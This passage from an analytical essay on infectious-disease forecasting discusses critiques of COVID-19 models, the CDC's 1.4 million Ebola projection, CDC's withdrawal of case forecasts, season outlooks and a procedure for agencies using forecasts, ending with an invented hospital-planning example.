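The critics also tested four models on state death counts one day ahead. In most states, fewer than 20 percent of the forecasts were within 10 percent of the reported number. That test is very strict for small counts. If a state's expected number of deaths is 10 a day and the actual number varies only by chance, even a perfect forecaster will be within 10 percent of the reported number on only about 24 percent of days. The critics also found that only one of the four models had 95 percent intervals that contained close to 95 percent of outcomes. This result is harder to excuse, because a good interval allows for chance. Later evaluations of the forecast hubs found the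 same overconfidence.

Their last example is the spread of forecasts in the US hub on 3 June 2020. Eight models forecast between 2,419 and 11,190 deaths for a single week about a month later. From the daily averages that Ioannidis and colleagues give, about 3,600 to 4,200 people a week died in late June and early July, so the outcome was within the range, near its lower end. The highest forecast alone would have badly misled a planner, but seeing all eight would have shown how little the modellers agreed.

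Ioannidis also made a failed forecast. In April 2020 he said that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 deaths in the United States that season, but the count was three times that by the end of June. Gelman criticised the paper for leaving this out, and a later version discusses it. Ioannidis says he had behaved "like an expert", endorsed a number because journalists want certainty, and underestimated how unprotected nursing homes were. The episode supports two of the claims above, since even a leading critic of forecasting made a forecast, and he could learn from the mistake because he had given a number.

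The best case against the claim about accuracy came later, in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, which compares models of reported cases with two simple rules. About two thirds of the models did worse than assuming no change, a third did worse than a straight line, and ensembles did no better than other types. The paper scored models by the percentage error of their middle estimate, which favours low forecasts and ignores intervals. Lopez and colleagues found mostly the same for cases, although they rated ensembles higher.

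This result does not hold for deaths. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the organisers of the German and Polish hub pooled their two study periods. The ensemble's death forecasts were well calibrated and clearly beat the baseline even at the longer horizons, while its case forecasts did so only one week ahead and, to a lesser degree, two weeks ahead. The claim that the best forecasts beat "no change" therefore holds up to about four weeks ahead for ensembles of death forecasts, but only one or two weeks ahead for cases.

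Ioannidis and colleagues call abolishing forecasting "probably impossible (and even undesirable)". They want governments to pay for better data, and modellers to publish full probability distributions, share data and code, and keep checking their models against new outcomes. They also want forecasts to cover the effects of control measures on other diseases and on the economy. They doubted that modellers could register models in advance, but the German and Polish organisers registered their whole study two months after the paper's final version. The hubs have adopted much of the rest, but they still forecast only the disease, so governments have to get estimates of the other harms elsewhere.

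### The 2014 Ebola projection

In September 2014, the CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January 2015. By July 2015, laboratories had confirmed about 13,800 cases in the two countries.

Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues describe the spreadsheet-based compartmental model behind the number in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. In the model, how many people a patient infects depends on whether that patient is in a treatment unit, isolated at home, or at home without effective isolation. They fitted the model to cases reported up to late August, when the total was doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone, and assumed that control measures and people's behaviour would not change.

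The model gave 8,000 cases by the end of September and 550,000 by 20 January. That is about six doublings in 112 days, or one every 18 days. With a doubling time of 25 days, the January figure would have been about 180,000.

The team then multiplied the total by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. They got this factor by comparing the number of occupied beds in the model with an expert estimate of the number actually in use. BuzzFeed News' *What Are The Chances 1.4 Million People Will Really Get Ebola?* reports that the estimate was for a single day in Liberia, because Meltzer could not get reliable figures for Sierra Leone. More than half of the 1.4 million therefore depended on that one-day estimate. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) reports that the agency later lowered the factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2 for Sierra Leone.

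At first the model was accurate. Its predicted totals were within 9 percent of the reported ones eleven days after its data ended in Liberia and sixteen days after in Sierra Leone. These totals include cases already known at the start, so the error for new cases alone was larger. If cases had kept doubling every 20 days, the two countries would have had about 45,000 by 19 November. On that day, the count for the whole epidemic was just over 14,000, and CDC's director said the summer's projections would not come to pass (Stobbe, 2014, *US official drops worst-case Ebola estimate*).

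Whether this was a failure depends on what the number was for. CDC officials had asked Meltzer how bad the epidemic could get if nobody did anything more, according to KSL, a news site. Meltzer and colleagues stated that condition and wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once aid arrived. They also warned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, but published one that ran nearly five months beyond their data. In the news coverage collected in KFF's *CDC Report Estimates Up To 1.4M Ebola Cases By January 2015*, CNN kept the condition in its opening sentence, while the New York Times headline gave the 1.4 million figure without it.

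The dates in Liberia don't support one argument that defenders of CDC's Ebola projection could make, that it proved wrong because the world acted on its warning. *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* puts the country's worst week at 1 to 7 September, more than two weeks before CDC published. Modellers could not see the decline coming at the time. *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak* (Althaus, 2014) used data up to the end of August and found no decline in Liberia's reproduction number. In Sierra Leone the worst week came in late November, so a warning in September could have helped there. But the US government and international organisations had already promised more aid when the report appeared. Officials may have seen the projection earlier, but there is little evidence that it prompted the response.

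Chretien and colleagues reviewed 66 modelling studies in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* and found that most forecasts also predicted many more cases than occurred. Such overestimates are to be expected when modellers assume that growth will continue and frightened communities then change how they care for the sick and bury the dead.

The most useful results in the CDC report attracted less attention. In the model, the epidemic would almost end by 20 January if about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or effectively isolated by late December. New cases would peak at 1,335 a day if the increase in treatment beds began on 23 September, and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later. These results gave officials a target and an estimate of how much delay would raise the peak. The threefold difference between the peaks doesn't depend on the correction for unreported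 cases.

The emptywheel blog post *Ebola Outbreak Finally Receding in Sierra Leone* goes further and calls the modelling "incredibly accurate", because a scenario with interventions gave 25,000 to 30,000 cases by January. But picking the closest scenario after the event is no fairer a test than picking the worst one. The 1.4 million figure was a reasonable answer to the question officials asked but a very bad forecast, and CDC could have reduced the confusion by leading with the harm that delay would cause. CDC's next projections, in *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases*, had upper and lower bounds and ran about ten weeks ahead, to March 2015.

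### Forecasts that change the outcome

If people read that a wave is coming and stay at home, the wave may be smaller than the forecast. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* describes behaviour, predictions and the epidemic as evolving together in this way. Taleb and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge such a forecast by its later accuracy. Ioannidis and colleagues fear that modellers will use this argument to blame every gap between forecast and outcome on the measures that followed. Both worries are reasonable, so it matters which forecasts a reaction can affect.

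The public's reaction to a forecast takes time to affect the data, so it can't explain every forecast error. In the earlier example, the transmission rate β falls from 0.26 to 0.18 per day when people become cautious. If readers react three days after publication and patients reach hospital ten days after infection, admissions will match the forecast for the first 12 days. The forecast will be about 1.6 times too high on day 14 and nearly five times too high on day 28. The reaction therefore can't explain a large error in a one-week forecast of admissions, and evaluators can score such forecasts in the ordinary way. Forecasts of deaths stay unaffected for longer because of the delay between infection and death. The problem is serious for forecasts of cases and admissions three or four weeks ahead.

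The use of a forecast also matters, because some responses to it can make it wrong. Public warnings and restrictions can do this by changing how many people fall ill. Opening a hospital ward has no such effect, so a forecast used for staffing doesn't have this problem.

A forecaster can sometimes include the reaction. Suppose a hospital would admit 200 patients if nobody reacted, and that for every two admissions above 100 in the published forecast, cautious behaviour prevents one. If the forecaster publishes f, the outcome is

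200 − 0.5 × (f − 100)

If people react to a published forecast of 200 admissions in a way that reduces admissions to 150, the forecast looks too high, whereas a forecast of 167 might come true because it leads to about 167 admissions. But forecasters rarely know how strongly people will react, and sometimes no single number can be right. If a government closes schools whenever the forecast exceeds 150, and closing them cuts admissions from 200 to 100, then a forecast of 200 leads to 100 admissions and a forecast of 100 leads to 200. The modeller should publish two conditional forecasts in this case, 200 admissions with schools open and 100 with schools closed.

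Evaluators can still test conditional forecasts if the modeller records the assumptions at the time. If schools closed, evaluators can score the forecast that assumed closure. If something else happened, they can rerun the original model with the measures governments took. This tests how well the model describes transmission, but not how well anyone foresaw the policy. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, conclude that such changes make forecasts less accurate, so it is useful to separate errors in modelling transmission from errors in predicting policy.

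A forecast that turns out too high can also be informative. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, who published forecasts almost daily in spring 2020, explain on VoxEU that a clear drop below an extrapolated trend can be a sign that a policy is working. But a testing backlog, or caution that began before the policy, would produce the same drop. Anyone who claims that a forecast was too high because people heeded it should be able to show that people changed their behaviour after the warning and that the outcome changed after the expected delay.

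### False alarms, trust and fairness

Even an accurate forecast can lead to harm if it leaves out other outcomes that matter. Ioannidis and colleagues blame forecasts of overwhelmed hospitals for much of the damage in spring 2020. Hospitals postponed cancer treatment and other care, lost income and laid off staff. People with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals. Officials moved thousands of infected patients into nursing homes to free beds, which may have greatly increased deaths there.

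The forecasts probably deserve only part of the blame. Fear of the virus also kept patients away, and a forecast that hospitals will run out of beds does not justify placing infectious patients among the people most likely to die. But the objection is a good one, because a forecast of COVID-19 admissions quantifies only one danger. The critics' remedy also relies on modelling. To show the harm of long lockdowns, they cite an estimate of 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025, which is a longer-range projection than most of those they attack.

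Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, argue that the risks are "far from symmetric", since underestimating a pandemic is much worse than overestimating it. This is a reason to accept more false alarms, but the harm they do still matters. Better forecasts can reduce that harm, as Tetlock and colleagues illustrate with hypothetical curves for a more skilled and a less skilled group of forecasters. To catch 84 percent of real threats, the more skilled group raises a false alarm in 50 percent of harmless cases and the less skilled group in 67 percent. In 100 weeks with 10 surges, both groups would catch about eight surges, but the more skilled group would raise 45 false alarms and the less skilled group 60. Relying on the more skilled group would therefore avoid 15 unnecessary responses, though most of its alarms would still be false.

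Bad forecasts can also reduce public trust. In May 2020 New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said of the state's projections, "They were all wrong." *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* warns that models on a health agency's website appear to have official approval that many have not earned. The critics do not measure how much bad forecasts have reduced trust, so the size of this harm is unknown. Good forecasts can also look like failures. If an agency warns on ten occasions of a 30 percent chance of a surge, about seven of those warnings should come to nothing, and the public will probably remember those seven unless the agency publishes its whole record.

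Most of the case models that Lopez and colleagues tested performed worse in small places, so a state that tells every county to use the same forecasting system to staff its clinics will help people in large cities more than people in rural counties. CDC warned that its Ebola model did not account for differences between regions and was not meant for local planning.

Uneven testing can be worse, because forecasts can still score well. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 infections a week, but one detects 40 percent of them and the other 20 percent. Accurate forecasts of reported cases would be 400 and 200. If the state divides 300 courses of an antiviral drug in proportion to these forecasts, the first town gets 200 and the second 100, although their needs are the same. Both forecasts would get a perfect score, because evaluators would compare them with the same incomplete counts. Hospital admissions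 depend less on testing, but they also understate the need in places where people struggle to reach a hospital.

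## Conditions for using forecasts responsibly

Many forecasts failed because people relied on them for a target, place or epidemic phase where nobody had shown they worked. A health agency can avoid many of these failures by taking nine steps, most of them before the season starts.

### A procedure for a health agency

1. Name the decision, the person who will make it and the last day on which they can, because a forecast that comes too late to act on is useless. The agency should also set the probability at which it will act, based on the cost of each kind of mistake, because it is easy to justify a convenient threshold once the forecast has arrived. If nobody can say which number would change the plan, the agency has skipped this step.

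2. Check that forecasts have been accurate for this target, at this horizon, in places of this size. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths beat the persistence baseline up to four weeks ahead, but case forecasts did so reliably for only a week or two. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found that influenza forecasts generally beat the baseline by more in populous states such as Texas than in places like Alaska. *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* also found large differences between counties, which population size helped to explain. Quoting a national score to justify a county's decision is a sign that nobody checked.

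3. Ask for a prospective record against the baseline, made of forecasts that the team submitted before the outcomes were known. It should cover at least one full wave. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who include the leaders of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, warn that forecasts three and four weeks ahead can look accurate for months and then fail for a sustained period. A team that offers only a chart of its model fitted to past data has not supplied a record.

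4. Check recent calibration, above all during growth. In the 2023–24 influenza season, nine models had 95 percent intervals that contained more than 90 percent of outcomes, but coverage across the models was lowest at the peak. The agency should pick out the growth weeks by what the data showed when the team made each forecast, not by what happened next. A single coverage figure for a whole season suggests that nobody looked at growth separately.

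5. Prefer an ensemble. FluSight's beat 27 of 28 individual models in 2023–24, and it beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. There are exceptions. In California, two single models consistently beat the ensemble, though the rankings varied from county to county. A model's recent success is a poor reason to switch to it, since *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* found that a model's rank in recent weeks did not reliably predict its later rank. An agency that changes models every few weeks is probably chasing luck.

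6. Check the data on the day. On 1 February 2021 Austin, Texas, reported almost 6,000 old cases at once, and two weeks later a winter storm largely stopped reporting. A model can mistake the first event for a surge and the second for a collapse. Someone at the agency should know how many hospitals reported last week, and if nobody does, the forecast isn't ready to use.

7. Publish the intervals and the past scores with the forecast. Readers otherwise tend to treat the median as a promise, and they can't tell a reliable forecast from an unreliable one. A press release with one number and no record is the obvious sign of omission.

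8. Decide in advance when to stop using the forecast and what would bring it back. People who have built a forecasting system, or grown used to one, will find reasons to keep it going. If staff are debating the criteria in the middle of a surge, they have left it too late.

9. Use scenario projections for anything more than about four weeks away. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* describes it as generally accepted that accuracy falls rapidly beyond a month. The agency should state each scenario's assumptions and check whether they still hold as the season goes on. A scenario that appears in a briefing without its assumptions has turned into a forecast that nobody has tested.

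### Telling people how uncertain a forecast is

CDC's archived page *COVID-19 Forecasts* stated that 820,000 to 2,000,000 new US cases "will likely be reported" for the week ending 23 January 2021. It was right to give a range, but "likely" could mean a 50 percent or a 95 percent chance, which call for different plans. The page also predicted falling cases in ten states and territories and described the trend in all the others as "uncertain or predicted to remain stable". A hospital needs to know which of the two applies, because it can keep its usual roster if cases will be stable but needs a reserve if the trend is uncertain.

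*Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dashboard in Austin that drew 100 simulated futures as separate lines on one graph. If 12 of the lines rise above the number of intensive-care beds, the model's estimate of the chance of running out is about 12 percent. Readers can also see how high each simulated wave goes, which a median curve does not show. But the lines show only the uncertainty in the model. Austin's 95 percent intervals for occupied hospital beds contained 92.9 percent of outcomes one week ahead and 87.9 percent three weeks ahead, so the lines should have been somewhat more spread out.

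Forecasters should print their past record beside the graph in plain words, for example "in the last 20 weeks when admissions were rising, the true number was outside our range six times". That is more useful than a general caution. *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), a notice from the US Department of Health and Human Services, correctly warned readers not to rely on ensembles to decide whether or when trends would change rapidly, but it did not report how often or how badly the forecasts had missed.

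### How CDC stopped publishing case forecasts

CDC first posted ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases on 6 August 2020. Their coverage was already very poor that November, but CDC kept posting them for another year. Lopez and colleagues note that the forecasts also appeared on other government web pages, and that people had cited them as useful for personal decisions about risk.

The hub's leaders reviewed the ensemble's record in late August 2021, during the Delta wave. Reich and colleagues found that the ensemble beat the baseline on average for every target and horizon, and that its 95 percent intervals one week ahead contained 89 to 92 percent of outcomes. Coverage for cases three and four weeks ahead was below 80 percent. Coverage was much worse in some weeks than on average. For cases and hospital admissions, though not for deaths, there were runs of weeks in more than one wave when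 the intervals contained less than half of the outcomes.

On 6 September the hub cut its official case forecasts from four weeks to two. On 27 September it cut them to one week, and admissions forecasts from 28 days to 14. It kept producing the longer forecasts for research. Reich and colleagues say they had set no criteria beforehand. After looking at the graphs, they adopted an informal rule that a forecast was fit to publish if its coverage never stayed below 50 percent for more than three consecutive weeks. Virtually all of the forecasts they suspended had broken this rule.

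CDC decided which forecast horizons to show using its own criteria, which changed over time. The last set of case forecasts it posted, in December 2021 after Omicron arrived, had the worst average weighted interval score (WIS) since the forecasts began, for the country, the states and the large counties. CDC stopped posting case forecasts that month. In January 2022, HHS announced that teams' forecasts would still be collected but not summarised "until sustained improvements in performance are observed". CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023) gives February 2022 as the end date, probably because the pause had become permanent by then, and adds that changes in testing had made the share of cases captured in the data uncertain.

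If CDC had adopted the hub's informal rule when it started in August 2020, the rule would probably have removed the three- and four-week case forecasts by early 2021, at least half a year before the hub did, because the failures spanned more than one wave. The ensemble kept beating the baseline on average, so an agency that watched only the average score would never have removed them.

The same rule would have been too slow for Omicron. It requires four bad weeks in a row, and the agency can score a forecast only after the outcome arrives. A one-week forecast would therefore remain published for four weeks after the first bad one, and a four-week forecast for seven. Omicron cases in the United States peaked about a month after the December forecasts, so the rule would have removed forecasts around the peak at the earliest, later than CDC did using its own judgment.

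A faster rule for suspending forecasts would cause some false alarms. Forecasts for different states tend to miss in the same weeks. If they always did, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have every state fall outside its 95 percent interval in one week in 20. Two such weeks in a row would happen by chance about once in 400 pairs of consecutive weeks if the weeks were independent, and somewhat more often in practice. An agency could reasonably attach a warning to a one-week forecast after one bad week and suspend it after two in a row. Four-week forecasts made in successive weeks mostly cover the same period, so a single surprise can make several of them miss, and the agency may prefer to wait longer before suspending them.

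The rule also has to specify the conditions for publishing a withdrawn forecast again. HHS did not define "sustained improvements". Reich and colleagues wanted to see good forecasts through both the rise and the fall of another wave. This is sensible because almost any model looks accurate in a quiet month, but the condition can only work if teams keep submitting forecasts while the agency isn't publishing them.

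Withdrawing forecasts has a drawback, because planners without a forecast will mostly assume no change, which was less accurate on average than the ensemble. Forecasters could instead widen the intervals to match past errors, but Reich and colleagues feared that this could make them too wide to be useful. Shortening the horizon first, as the hub did, keeps the shorter-range forecasts that are still useful.

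### CDC's season outlooks

For planning beyond a few weeks, CDC publishes an outlook each August for the coming winter's COVID-19, influenza and RSV, and later compares it with what happened. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* is the first of these comparisons. Rates in the table are weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people.

| Season and measure | What CDC expected | What happened | Match |
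|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25, combined peak | Similar to or lower than the previous 21 | 19.3 | Yes |
| 2024–25, influenza peak | Similar to or lower than the previous season | First high-severity season since 2017–18 | No |
| 2024–25, COVID-19 peak | 7.2 to 9.7 (Scenario A) or 4.2 to 5.8 (Scenario B) | 4.2 | Scenario B only |
| 2025–26, combined peak | Within 20 percent of the previous 19.5 | 16.6 | Yes |
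| 2025–26, influenza | In line with a moderate season | Moderate, peak of 13.3 | Yes |
| 2025–26, COVID-19 peak | Similar to or higher than the previous 4.2 | 2.0 | No |
| 2025–26, RSV peak | Within 20 percent of the previous 3.9 | 3.0 | Narrowly missed |

CDC counts the RSV result as a match because the peak was "approximately 20% lower", but the published rates give 23 percent.

Hospitals need the combined peak to plan their total number of beds, and the outlook's forecast of it was right in both seasons, partly because errors cancelled out. In 2024–25 influenza was much worse than expected, while COVID-19 and RSV were below the previous year. An agency that had used the outlook to order influenza drugs could easily have run short. "About the same as last year, give or take 20 percent" is close to a persistence forecast, and two seasons are too few to show that expert judgment adds anything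 to it.

The COVID-19 scenarios show why an agency has to keep checking its assumptions. In August 2024 CDC assumed in both scenarios that a variant able to escape much of people's immunity would emerge by November. None did, so Scenario B rested on a false assumption even though its projection was close to the truth. In December CDC replaced the scenarios with one that included such a variant and one that didn't, and the second correctly projected a winter wave smaller than the summer's. The August 2025 scenarios gave a median peak date of 10 January, close to the actual peak in the first days of the month, but overestimated the peak's height. One explanation CDC suggests is that a large late-summer wave had left more people immune.

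Differences between surveillance systems also limit how precisely anyone can judge an outlook. One system recorded a 2024–25 COVID-19 peak of 4.2 and another recorded 5.5, about 30 percent higher.

For CDC's 2024–25 outlook, experts gave a 54 percent chance to a combined peak similar to the previous season's. That statement is a forecast because it gives a probability, although CDC says the outlook was not intended as one. CDC should keep publishing such probabilities, because people could check them after ten or twenty seasons.

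### What happened when agencies used forecasts

Juliette Paireau and colleagues built an ensemble to anticipate hospital demand in France, combining several models that used early predictors of admissions. It came into use on 15 January 2021, according to Institut Pasteur's *Development of an ensemble model to anticipate short-term COVID-19 hospital demand*. Panellists at the 2023 workshop described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness* said that France had used regional forecasts successfully to decide on lockdowns and to move patients between regions. Moving patients is a particularly good use of forecasts because it depends on which regions' hospitals will fill up first and doesn't change how many people fall ill. The workshop report gives no figures for what the transfers achieved.

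The most detailed account comes from Austin. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) used a compartmental model to choose the number of daily admissions at which the city should tighten restrictions. They sought thresholds that kept intensive care within capacity in 95 percent of simulated epidemics with as few days of strict measures as possible. The chosen thresholds led to a median of 14 days in the strictest stage over a year, while a rule based on France's system led to 39 days and a 38 percent chance of running out of beds. The comparison favours the team's thresholds because they were optimised with the same model that generated the simulated epidemics.

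The city changed stage when actual admissions crossed a threshold, so an error in the three-week forecast could not trigger a lockdown by itself. The model mattered when conditions changed, as in October 2020, when the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200 and the team lowered the thresholds. The city entered the strictest stage on 23 December and opened an overflow site in a convention centre on 9 January. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at 190 three days later.

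By March 2021, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in Houston's county. The lower death rate is encouraging, but the populations also differ in age, income and housing, and the comparison comes from the people who designed the system. Fox and colleagues report that the forecasts tended to be too high around the peaks, and suggest that people became more careful when the city publicised them. That is possible, but the model also could not anticipate the new restrictions.

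Projections have a weaker record when used to choose sites for vaccine trials, which get answers sooner where many people are catching the disease. Between June and August 2020, Houdroge and colleagues used an agent-based model, which simulates individual people, to project infections in 72 places for the weeks when the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine trials were due to start recruiting, two to three months later. Reported cases were within the projected range in only 27 places, and they were above it in 78 percent of the rest. For Paris, the team projected that at most about 0.5 percent of residents would test positive in 30 days, but 3.7 percent did. The projections were right in 25 of the 51 places where the team had guessed future restrictions correctly, and in 2 of the 21 where it had guessed wrongly.

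A trial organiser mostly needs to know which places will have the most infections, and a projection that is too low everywhere can still rank them correctly. But the organisers also considered other models and practical matters such as logistics, so it is hard to tell whether these projections led them to choose better sites.

There is good evidence that officials used forecasts, but weak evidence that the forecasts improved their decisions. None of these accounts compares a place that had forecasts with a similar place, chosen in advance, that had none. Most come from the modellers. Fox and colleagues think the main value of their work was arguably a shared understanding of the risk, which is plausible but hard to measure. The Australian evaluators counted a forecast as successful when its error was about the size that a new policy would explain. This is reasonable only if someone writes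 down the policy's expected effect before seeing the outcome.

Hospitals could cheaply collect better evidence on whether forecasts help them plan staffing. Each week, the manager would write down how many beds to staff before seeing the forecast and again afterwards. After two winters in a dozen hospitals, comparing both numbers with the patients who arrived would show whether the forecast had saved money or prevented shortages.

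### A worked check for a small region

In this invented example, a region of 250,000 people has two hospitals that can together handle 70 influenza admissions a week. On a Wednesday in December, the manager receives a forecast for the week starting in 18 days. The median is 40 admissions, with a 50 percent interval of 29 to 55 and a 95 percent interval of 16 to 101. The manager goes through the steps.

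| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Decision | Open an extra ward if the chance of more than 70 admissions is above 20 percent |
| Deadline | The ward takes 14 days to open, so the manager must decide by Sunday |
| Skill at three weeks | Relative WIS of 0.91 for the region and 0.70 for the whole state |
| Record | 50 forecasts over two winters, all submitted before the outcomes |
| Calibration | 95 percent intervals contained 45 of 50 outcomes |
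| Model | Median ensemble of nine models |
| Data | The smaller hospital has not reported last week's admissions |
| Stopping rule | Not triggered, since the last four outcomes were inside the intervals |
| After week four | The ward contract lasts eight weeks, so the manager also needs scenarios |

If the forecast is roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, it gives a 12 percent chance of more than 70 admissions, which would mean keeping the ward closed. But the forecast started from 24 recorded admissions, and the missing hospital usually has a quarter of the region's total, so the true number was probably about 32. Raising the whole forecast by a third gives a median of 53 and a 28 percent chance of more than 70, which changes the decision. The missing reports also hid some of the growth, so a proper rerun would probably give an even higher chance.

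The manager then looks at the 14 past forecasts made after two weeks of rising admissions. The outcome was above the 50 percent interval in six of them, compared with the three or four expected from a calibrated model. Fourteen forecasts are too few to prove that the model underpredicts during growth, but they give no reason to reduce the 28 percent.

Waiting a week for a better forecast would mean opening the ward three days late, so the manager asks the forecasters for a rerun by Friday. If it confirms the higher figure, the manager opens the ward and tells staff: "We expect about 53 influenza admissions that week. There is roughly a 3 in 10 chance of more than 70, more than our current wards can take. Over the last two winters, the true number was outside our 95 percent range in 5 of 50 forecasts."
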